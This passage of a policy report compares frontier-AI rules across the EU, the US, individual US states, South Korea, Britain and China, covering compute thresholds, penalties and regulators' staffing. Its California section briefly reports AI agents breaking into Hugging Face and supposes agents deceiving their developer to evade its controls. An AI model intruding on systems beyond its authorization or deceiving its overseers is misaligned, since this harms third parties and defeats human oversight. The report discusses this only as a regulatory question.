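| China | Nobody | Nobody | Cyberspace Administration reviews public services | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |

### The federal threshold and its replacement

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Executive Order 14110 had two definitions of the models it covered. One described models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The other was a placeholder threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The placeholder determined who had to report until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, which the order required it to update regularly.

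The US Department of Commerce could have chosen conditions other than compute, so it formally had at least as much freedom as the European Commission has. Its reporting powers came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that makes it a crime to wilfully withhold required information. But the threshold existed only in an executive order, and President Trump cancelled it by revoking the order in January 2025. Repealing a threshold set by statute would have required a vote in both houses of Congress.

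The US federal government still tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has no compute threshold to apply. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or fine one that refuses.

In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary accord. NDTV Profit reported that Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that he called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord needs no compute threshold because it applies to named companies, but it does not cover developers that have not signed, and courts cannot enforce it.

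### California

The final version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds from January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a working group to design a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote the group's report.

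The law that followed, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the compute threshold in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, on whether the definition still describes the most advanced models.

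The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone else can verify this. An outsider would currently struggle to do so. A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, with its release date, languages and intended uses, but California has no equivalent of the EU's duty to notify, and the developer need not disclose the model's training compute to the public or to any state official.

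California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute imposes the 15-day duty on every developer of a frontier model, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) attributes it to large developers. The largest developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

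The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably met none of these conditions. It could still have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

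Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. The law gives neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services a specific power to demand training logs or evaluate a model, so an investigator would have to rely on the state's general powers.

An employee might supply the missing information. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation to the Attorney General, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the computing cluster, and who knows how long the chips ran, may not be covered and would then have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

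### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

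New York created a stronger supervisor. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring more information from developers where this would make models safer or more transparent. It cannot replace the statute's 10^26 threshold by rule, but from 2028 it may recommend in its annual reports that the legislature do so.

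The largest developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts. The law does not require the statement to include training compute, but it lets the office require additional information. By adding one question to the form, the office could obtain a declared compute figure for each model, which California lacks. It is not clear whether the office intends to do so.

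Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed $10 million and $30 million. After notice and a hearing, the office can itself charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. This is in addition to the company's share of the office's costs.

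Illinois copied most of New York's law in SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definitions, 72-hour deadline, daily charge and maximum penalties are the same. Incident reports go to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027, and write and follow a safety framework from 2028.

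Illinois's main addition is an annual audit, also required from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first such requirement in the United States. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the Act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the premises and take no notes.

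After the audit, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the two state authorities. The authorities can request access to the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets that the auditor saw.

Even a thorough audit would not find a model that its developer had misclassified. The auditor checks whether a large developer follows its framework and has published what it should, and only a company that accepts that it is a large developer will hire an auditor. A company that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations but claimed 9 × 10^25 would not commission an audit.

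### Adding a revenue test

All three states combine the compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
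| Up to 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties |
| More than 10^26 operations | Publish a basic transparency report; report critical incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; civil penalties apply |

Earlier proposals used cost instead. SB 1047's final version covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that this condition made no difference at first, because a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, but would have exempted larger and larger models as compute became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, such a run would already have cost only about $70 million. A revenue test does not weaken as compute becomes cheaper, and an official can check it against audited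 accounts.

Combining a compute threshold with a revenue test exempts large companies in other industries, which a revenue test alone could cover. It also means that a university with an enormous model has few duties. A small laboratory owned by a large company can't avoid the heavier duties, however, because its parent's revenue counts.

The revenue test misses well-funded companies with few customers. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the most capable models in the world and sell almost nothing in its first year. It would have to report critical incidents, but the Attorney General could not collect a civil penalty if it failed to, because all three laws reserve those penalties for large frontier developers. The EU has no such gap, because its duties depend on the model rather than the provider's revenue.

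The three states also count compute a little differently from the EU. They expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the Commission's annex does not mention by name, but they do not expressly include the generation of training data. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, the total under the Commission's rule would be 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the developer could reasonably declare 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

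A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not seem to count as a frontier developer in California or New York, because to count as one, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Illinois words its definition differently, leaving more room for dispute about whether such a company qualifies.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

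The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order that, according to IAPP, aims to limit their effect through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. New York enacted its law after that order, and Illinois followed in 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law by statute, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. No statute or judgment blocking any of these three laws appears to be public.

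California's AI law does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer doing secret work for the Pentagon could use the contract exception, but only for the duties that conflict with its contract.

All three states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. California and New York can do so only for incident reporting, and New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance for more of its Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Federal guidance could qualify too, so Congress might not have to act. The White House accord probably does not qualify, since its reported promises concern controls and auditors rather than incident reports.

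### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act leaves the compute threshold to the decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the Ministry of Science and ICT as the body in charge.

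Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* quotes a rule that places a system in South Korea's top class if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets criteria published by the science minister. The minister bases these criteria on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes them as the use of cutting-edge technology and a level of risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* confirms that a model must meet all the conditions, although it wrongly gives the threshold in operations per second.

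In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in the top class unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. In Korea, the ministry must apply further criteria to a model above the threshold before the safety duties apply, and the developer can argue that the model is not cutting-edge or not risky enough. This protects inefficient but harmless models, but it also makes it easy for officials to exempt every developer.

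So far, few models, if any, seem to have been in the class. Asia Business Daily reported that in September 2025 the ministry believed no model in Korea or abroad met the compute standard, though it expected some to do so soon. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that xAI had already used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. The ministry may have doubted the estimate, or may have had no declaration from xAI to confirm it. By January 2026, Asia News Network expected the thresholds to cover a very limited set of advanced models, according to its article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

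The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also send the results to the science minister, according to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The minister can open fact-finding investigations. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent. Korea launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and Article 12 of the Act later gave it a legal basis. The ministry that enforces the Act can draw on the institute's specialists.

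The maximum fine under South Korea's act is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. It applies to companies that do not tell users about AI, do not appoint a local agent, or disobey the minister's order to stop or correct a breach. A company that fails to assess a model's risks could therefore be fined only if the minister ordered it to do so and it disobeyed. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

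Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of rules: the Act, the decree, ministerial notices on how to comply, and non-binding guidelines. The notice on how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. That day, the Business Software Alliance, an industry body, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until work on revising the Act was finished.

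*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that where the government could not delay a rule, it deliberately narrowed the rule to cover as few companies as possible, and cites the high compute threshold as one example. The criticism is fair up to a point, but the threshold of 10^26 is no looser than California's and is close to what the Joint Research Centre's outside experts recommended for Europe. The act's extra criteria and tiny fines support the criticism better than the threshold does.

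### Britain and China

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced AI models, often before release, for dangers such as helping people make weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. No law specifies which models it should test, and developers give it access by agreement.

The institute chooses which models to examine by judgement. It can examine a small model that seems unusually good at biology and ignore a large one that does not, without having to defend a compute threshold in court. But developers don't have to tell it when they begin a large training run, and a company that refuses access breaks no law. If the institute's staff find a serious danger, they can warn the developer and ministers but cannot keep the model off the market.

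China regulates AI services offered to the public rather than large models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process. Providers are responsible for illegal content and must label certain AI-generated material. The authorities can warn a company, order it to correct a fault or suspend its service.

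A developer's training compute does not affect whether these rules apply. A small chatbot offered to the Chinese public needs the assessment, while a far larger model that is never offered to the public in mainland China falls outside the Interim Measures. This scope suits a government concerned about what people read, but it does little about a dangerous model that stays inside a laboratory. China's other laws on security and data may apply to such a model.

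### Two models in every jurisdiction

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $40 billion releases two general-purpose chatbots worldwide in January 2027. It trained one model with 3 × 10^25 operations and the other with 2 × 10^26, and the thresholds have not changed by then.

| Jurisdiction | Model trained with 3 × 10^25 | Model trained with 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Presumed to be in the top class; the company must notify the Commission | The same |
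| US federal, under the revoked order | No report | Report to the Commerce Department |
| US federal, now | No classification; testing only by agreement | The same |
| California | Not covered | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | Not covered | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement |
| Illinois | Not covered | Disclosure statement, transparency report and incident reports within 72 hours; framework and audit from 2028 |
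| South Korea | Not covered | Covered if it also meets the minister's criteria |
| United Kingdom | No classification; testing only by agreement | The same |
| China | Security assessment and filing, as a public service | The same |

Only the EU singles out the smaller model for its capability. If better training methods had made it the stronger of the two, the three American states would still ignore it, because none of them can designate a model below the threshold. The British institute could test it if the company agreed. The drawback of the EU's wider reach is that the Commission has to supervise the smaller model even if it turns out to be mediocre.

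If the company's revenue were $200 million instead of $40 billion, its EU duties for both models would stay the same. The American states would still require incident reports and a basic transparency report for the larger model, but no safety framework, disclosure statement or audit.

Penalties differ much more than thresholds do. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue, New York's and Illinois's $3 million for a repeated violation equals about 39 minutes, and South Korea's maximum equals about 16 seconds. The American fines apply to each violation, so they could add up, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity. But the fine itself would do little to deter a company of this size from hiding a model from California's government.

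### Experts and enforcers

Britain's institute and CAISI have specialists who can test a model, but neither can compel its developer to do anything. California's Attorney General has no such body to measure a model, which makes it harder to use the power to take a developer to court. Suppose an employee says that a model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations to train and the developer says 8 × 10^25. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to prove the higher figure to a judge, probably by hiring outside experts and demanding the logs in litigation. The EU's AI Office can ask for the same logs as part of its ordinary work.

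There is a case for not giving testers the power to impose penalties. Engineers may talk more freely to someone who cannot fine their employer, and a company may hand over an unfinished model, or one with its safeguards switched off, if the results will not be used against it. The only evidence on this from Europe is slight. OpenAI offered access in May 2026, before the Commission had enforcement powers, but the company knew those powers were coming.

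Companies that want a good reputation will let testers in voluntarily, but a company that has understated its training compute, which is the kind a regulator most needs to examine, has a strong reason to refuse. Classifying models by compute therefore requires at least one body with the power to demand records, even if another does most of the testing.

Enforcement and technical testing can stay in separate bodies if the law connects them. The law could let the enforcer commission tests from the experts and require the experts to report suspected breaches. American law does this only in part. California may send incident reports to the federal government, and so to CAISI, but CAISI has no duty to examine the model or reply. New York may manage without CAISI, because its office can write rules and charge developers for the cost of its work, which would let it build some expertise of its own.

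The EU and South Korea each largely rely on one body to classify models and enforce the rules. This makes it easier to act on a finding, but it also subjects both functions to the same political priorities. South Korea's science ministry, like the Commission, promotes the industry it supervises. The ministry also decides which models are risky enough to cover and whether to punish their developers.

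### What the bodies may tell each other

The American laws let officials share information more readily within the United States than abroad. California and Illinois may send incident reports to their legislatures, their governors, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security when they do. New York's office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities". Read broadly, that phrase could include another state's regulator or the AI Office in Brussels, although the statute's examples do not mention foreign bodies. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so competitors cannot obtain them that way.

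Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Under such an agreement, the Commission could tell a partner how much compute a provider had declared. It could not count on getting a figure in return, because California does not collect one and New York may never ask for one.

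Testers face fewer legal obstacles to cooperation because they can share methods without sharing a company's secrets. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. An international network launched that November also includes the EU's AI Office and South Korea's institute. If members agree on how to run a test, a British result can help an EU official decide what to ask a provider. The result cannot by itself place the model in a legal class, because the institutes apply no common threshold and the Commission has to make its own finding.

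Public information may prove more useful for finding undeclared models. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. By filing, a company acknowledges that it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the company sells its most advanced general-purpose model in Europe and the Commission has no notification for it, the Commission has good reason to ask why. A model's presence on the EU's list would not show that its developer had failed to file in New York, because the model may have used only slightly more than 10^25 operations, or fewer if the Commission designated it.

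## The staff, money and legal powers the work needs

### The people the AI Office has

In late July 2026, days before the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on models, several journalists reported how many people worked in the AI Office's safety unit, which examines the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gave 37. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a Commission official who said 38. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen had told Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Nobody explained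 how they had counted, and a few arrivals, departures or vacancies would account for the differences.

The same official told Soares that the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The two teams that enforce the Act therefore have about half the staff. The rest work on areas such as research, innovation and international relations. The European Commission counts administrative assistants and economists in the Office's total, as well as engineers and lawyers.

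The Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced more than 140 posts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. According to the European Business Review, the Office had around 85 people by early 2025, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act.

The EU AI Office was short of money from the start. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would pay for the Office, and the Commission replied that the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 contained no extra money for it (Euronews, 2024). The Office had to use money and posts moved from elsewhere. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

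### The 38 promised posts

The Commission got its new powers months before it got the additional staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported prematurely that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* said about 40 contract positions were expected to open during 2027.

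The posts were also meant for other work. They come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft of the Digital Omnibus, which estimated that the Office needed 53 full-time posts and could fill 15 of them by moving its own staff. People in these posts would supervise AI systems, such as chatbots whose developer also built the model, and run a sandbox, where companies test systems under supervision before selling them. The Commission wrote that its current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", which implies that it thought it had enough people for models. But Politis says the new posts will be spread across both enforcement teams, so some of the recruits may work on models.

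The draft budgeted about €7.7 million for all this in 2027. Of that, €4.86 million would pay for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, an average of about €101,000 each. The money would come from the Digital Europe programme, partly from its budget line for artificial intelligence, so hiring staff to supervise AI companies would leave slightly less to subsidise European AI.

### Britain, the United States and Ireland

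| Body | Date | Staff | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | July 2026 | 145 | All six teams, including those that promote AI |
| Its safety unit | July 2026 | 36 to 38 | Staff who examine the most capable models |
| Its compliance unit | July 2026 | 34 | Staff who enforce the rules on both models and systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250 | All staff, of whom about 90 are technical |
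| Irish Data Protection Commission | Reported June 2025 | 251 | All staff, for every kind of data protection case |

The British figures come from Transformer, which also reports that the institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. The comparison may slightly overstate Britain's advantage, because the article does not say how many years either sum covers. The institute has no law to enforce, so its technical staff can spend their time testing models instead of drafting requests that would stand up in court.

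CAISI, the American testing centre, operates on a smaller scale. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That was a one-year spending ceiling under the previous administration, so it is a poor guide to CAISI's current budget.

Ireland's data protection regulator is a useful comparison because many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Euronews (2025) reported that its staff had grown from 213 in early 2024 to 251. That is almost seven times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit, but the Irish regulator also received 11,091 new cases in the year, most of which did not involve the kind of technical investigation a training run requires. The Commission's own team for the Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026)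 reports that this team also had a larger staff than the AI Office, and years of experience in competition cases.

### What each task takes

Checking a declared compute figure takes engineers who have worked on large training runs. They have to read utilisation logs, notice when a stage of fine-tuning is missing, and judge whether an explanation about failed hardware is plausible. Setting compute thresholds also requires people who understand model training in detail, according to Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by Transformer. Very few people outside the developers have this experience, but the job needs only a handful because two good engineers can check several runs a year.

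Public bodies need more evaluators because one evaluator cannot easily replace another. Someone who can test whether a model finds flaws in software usually cannot judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work. According to tportal, the Commission has singled out four dangers: chemical, biological or nuclear attack; loss of control; cyber-attack; and mass manipulation. If the safety unit divided its 38 people evenly, each danger would get nine or ten, including managers and assistants. Virkkunen's remark that the technical staff lean towards cybersecurity suggests that biology gets fewer.

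Lawyers make up a small share of the staff, but the work depends heavily on them. The developers will have large law firms, and a badly drafted request gives a company grounds to refuse or delay. The Commission can also lose a case despite strong technical evidence if it makes an error over access to the file.

Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent will produce instructions for making one if the model does well. The officials who handle such results may need security clearance, which national authorities grant after checks that can take months. The Commission will also need secure computers if it ever demands a model's weights, because the theft of a leading model would do serious harm to the developer and quite possibly to everyone else. Europe's public supercomputers have suitable chips, but their operators built them for many researchers to share. It would be safer to test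 the model on the developer's own servers, with logging turned off where necessary. But the developer would then control the machine, and officials would have to trust that it was running the model the company sells.

### The hours available for each model

A rough estimate shows how far the present staff would go. Suppose that 36 people each work 44 weeks a year, which leaves eight weeks for holidays and illness, and that all of them work only on systemic-risk models:

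36 × 44 = 1,584 staff-weeks a year

This comes to about 106 staff-weeks for each model if the class contains 15 models, and about 26 if it contains 60. Fifteen is within the range that the Joint Research Centre's outside experts wanted the class to cover. Sixty is near the low end of one forecast for the end of 2026 under the present threshold. The table shows one way to divide the time, assumed for illustration and not a record of how the Office works.

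| Task, in staff-weeks per model per year | 15 models | 60 models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the compute figure and training records | 12 | 2 |
| Reading the risk assessment and security plan | 12 | 6 |
| Testing the model | 40 | 6 |
| Incidents, tip-offs and follow-up questions | 10 | 4 |
| Legal work | 12 | 3 |
| Management, training and maintaining test software | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 106 | 26 |

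With 15 models, two engineers can spend six weeks on each training run, which is enough time to review the logs and question the company about them. Two evaluators can spend five weeks on each of the four dangers. This would be real supervision, though a developer still spends far more on its own model.

With 60 models, an engineer has two weeks for each. That is enough time to compare the two standard estimates of training compute and ask the company about any difference, but not to audit a training run. Two evaluators have three weeks between them for each model. They could run standard benchmarks and repeat one or two of the company's own tests, but would have to rely on what the company told them for everything else.

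The Office doesn't have to divide its time equally. If it gave the ten most capable models 106 weeks each, it would have 524 weeks left for the other 50, or about ten each. Ten weeks is enough to read the notification and the risk assessment, but hardly enough to test anything. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, told Soares that with only about 35 people on enforcement, the Office should concentrate on the few providers building the most capable models. This is sensible advice, but the Office has to know which models those are. The estimate includes no time to look for models that nobody has notified, or to build a case for designating an efficient model below the threshold.

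Formal cases would quickly use up the spare staff time. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. If it did, and each case occupied six people for a year, the two would take 528 staff-weeks, a third of the total. That would leave about 70 staff-weeks per model if there were 15 models, or about 18 if there were 60. The compliance team would take on some of this work, but it also has to enforce the rules on AI systems.

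Several sources suggest a larger staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the likely need at more than 150. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. With 160 people, the Office would have 7,040 staff-weeks, or about 117 for each of 60 models. To supervise 60 models as closely as it could now supervise 15, it would need 144 people, four times the 36 in the estimate. Raising the threshold would achieve much the same without the expense of more staff, so it is hard to decide on staffing and the threshold separately.

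### Why the Commission hires slowly

Transformer found that the AI Office's job advertisements offered salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These jobs pay well by the standards of most professions, but technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to negotiate, while Britain's institute can pay more than the usual civil-service rates.

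No public body will match a developer's pay, but some people take the job anyway. The safety unit recruited researchers from Oxford and Google, and one from the British institute. Improving recruitment procedures may therefore be more useful than raising pay. According to Transformer, hiring takes several months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission normally employs only EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance their nationalities, though no rule requires that balance. Britain's institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. By autumn 2025, at least two members of the AI Office had moved there.

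Senior posts were empty for even longer. tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran it herself. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and had no direct experience of AI safety. His lack of experience may matter less than it seems, because the head of such a unit spends much of the week on procedure. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Politis reported in July 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had become chief scientific adviser.

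Conflict-of-interest rules further shrink the small pool of candidates. The people who best understand large training runs learned about them at a developer, and many own shares in that company. If the Commission makes them sell, it may cost them more than they would earn in years of public service. If it lets them keep the shares, it cannot let them work on cases about that company, or perhaps about its rivals. EU staff rules also allow the Commission to forbid or restrict a new job that an official takes within two years of leaving, so an engineer who plans to return to industry takes a risk by joining. These rules are worth having, but they favour people at the start or end of a career.

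### Contractors, secondments and fees

The Office has tried to buy some of the missing expertise. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported in May that the Commission had opened a €9 million tender in six lots. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the contractors will help the Office monitor compliance and assess risks. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk, and none of these five is about measuring training compute. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is worth €1.8 million and the one for cyber-attacks €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post written to interest safety researchers in such contracts.

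A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will supply attack scenarios, benchmarks for them and assessments of leading models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). SecureBio (2026), which will develop the biological tests, announced its part in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from CAISI, so the US and the EU are hiring from the same small group of specialists.

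Contractors give the Office skills it could not recruit, such as the ability to judge laboratory work on viruses. But much of their knowledge leaves when the contract ends, and someone inside the Office still has to understand the results well enough to defend them. Outside help isn't obviously cheap either, since €9 million would pay for about 89 contract staff for a year at €101,000 per post. It also brings conflicts of interest, because an organisation whose business is testing models is likely to have developers among its clients. The concern with SaferAI, which belongs to the FAR.AI group, is instead that it helped to organise a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". That isn't improper, but a provider facing a fine could cite it as a reason to doubt the evaluation.

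Secondment is cheaper because national experts' own governments go on paying their salaries while they work in Brussels. The draft Omnibus included five such experts. They bring contacts in the national authorities and take home what they learn. But five is few, and most governments are short of the same people. An expert is also in an awkward position if their home ministry wants lighter duties for its national champion and that company's model comes up for review. The scientific panel is another way round the Commission's hiring rules, since it can include experts from outside Europe, but its members are part-time.

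Supervisory fees would address the shortage of money. The Commission already charges the largest online platforms an annual supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act, and New York will charge large AI developers for its new office. The AI Act includes no such fee, and the draft Omnibus did not plan to fund any of its posts through one. Salaries for 160 contract staff would come to about €16 million a year, or €1.1 million for each of 15 providers, before any spending on computers. That amount would be negligible for a company with €40 billion in turnover but more than a tenth of sales for one with €10 million, so the fee would have to depend on turnover.

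The Commission could not copy the platform fee unchanged. That fee is capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, and a developer that spends more than it earns has no net income and would pay nothing. The Commission would also have to set the calculation method in the right type of legal act. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had not done so. A fee per model would be worse still, since it would give companies one more reason to declare 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. The usual objection to fees, that a regulator grows too close to the companies that pay for it, is weaker here because a company cannot choose its supervisor and the Commission could collect the money under a fixed formula that no single case affects.

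### Powers the bodies lack

More staff would not help where an agency lacks the legal power to obtain the information it needs. The AI Office can demand records from a model's provider, but it may not be able to demand them from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme would fill this gap by making cloud companies report very large training runs. The main objection is that cloud companies would have to disclose confidential information about their clients, including many that are training nothing dangerous. A European rule would also reach only some of the relevant data centres. A narrower power to ask a cloud company about one named customer, after that customer's own figures have raised doubts, would avoid most of these problems. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has either power.

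Regulators can see little of the models that a company uses only internally. The Commission's guidelines cover some of them, but perhaps not a model that only writes code for its developer's next model. Such use is growing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article in which Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, cites Anthropic's report that it has handed a rising share of its development work to AI. California's legislature has gone further than the EU by requiring the largest developers to send summaries of the risks of internal use to the state. In Europe, the objection to covering such models is partly constitutional. The AI Act rests on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which is about the internal market, and a model used only inside an office in San Francisco has little connection to that market.

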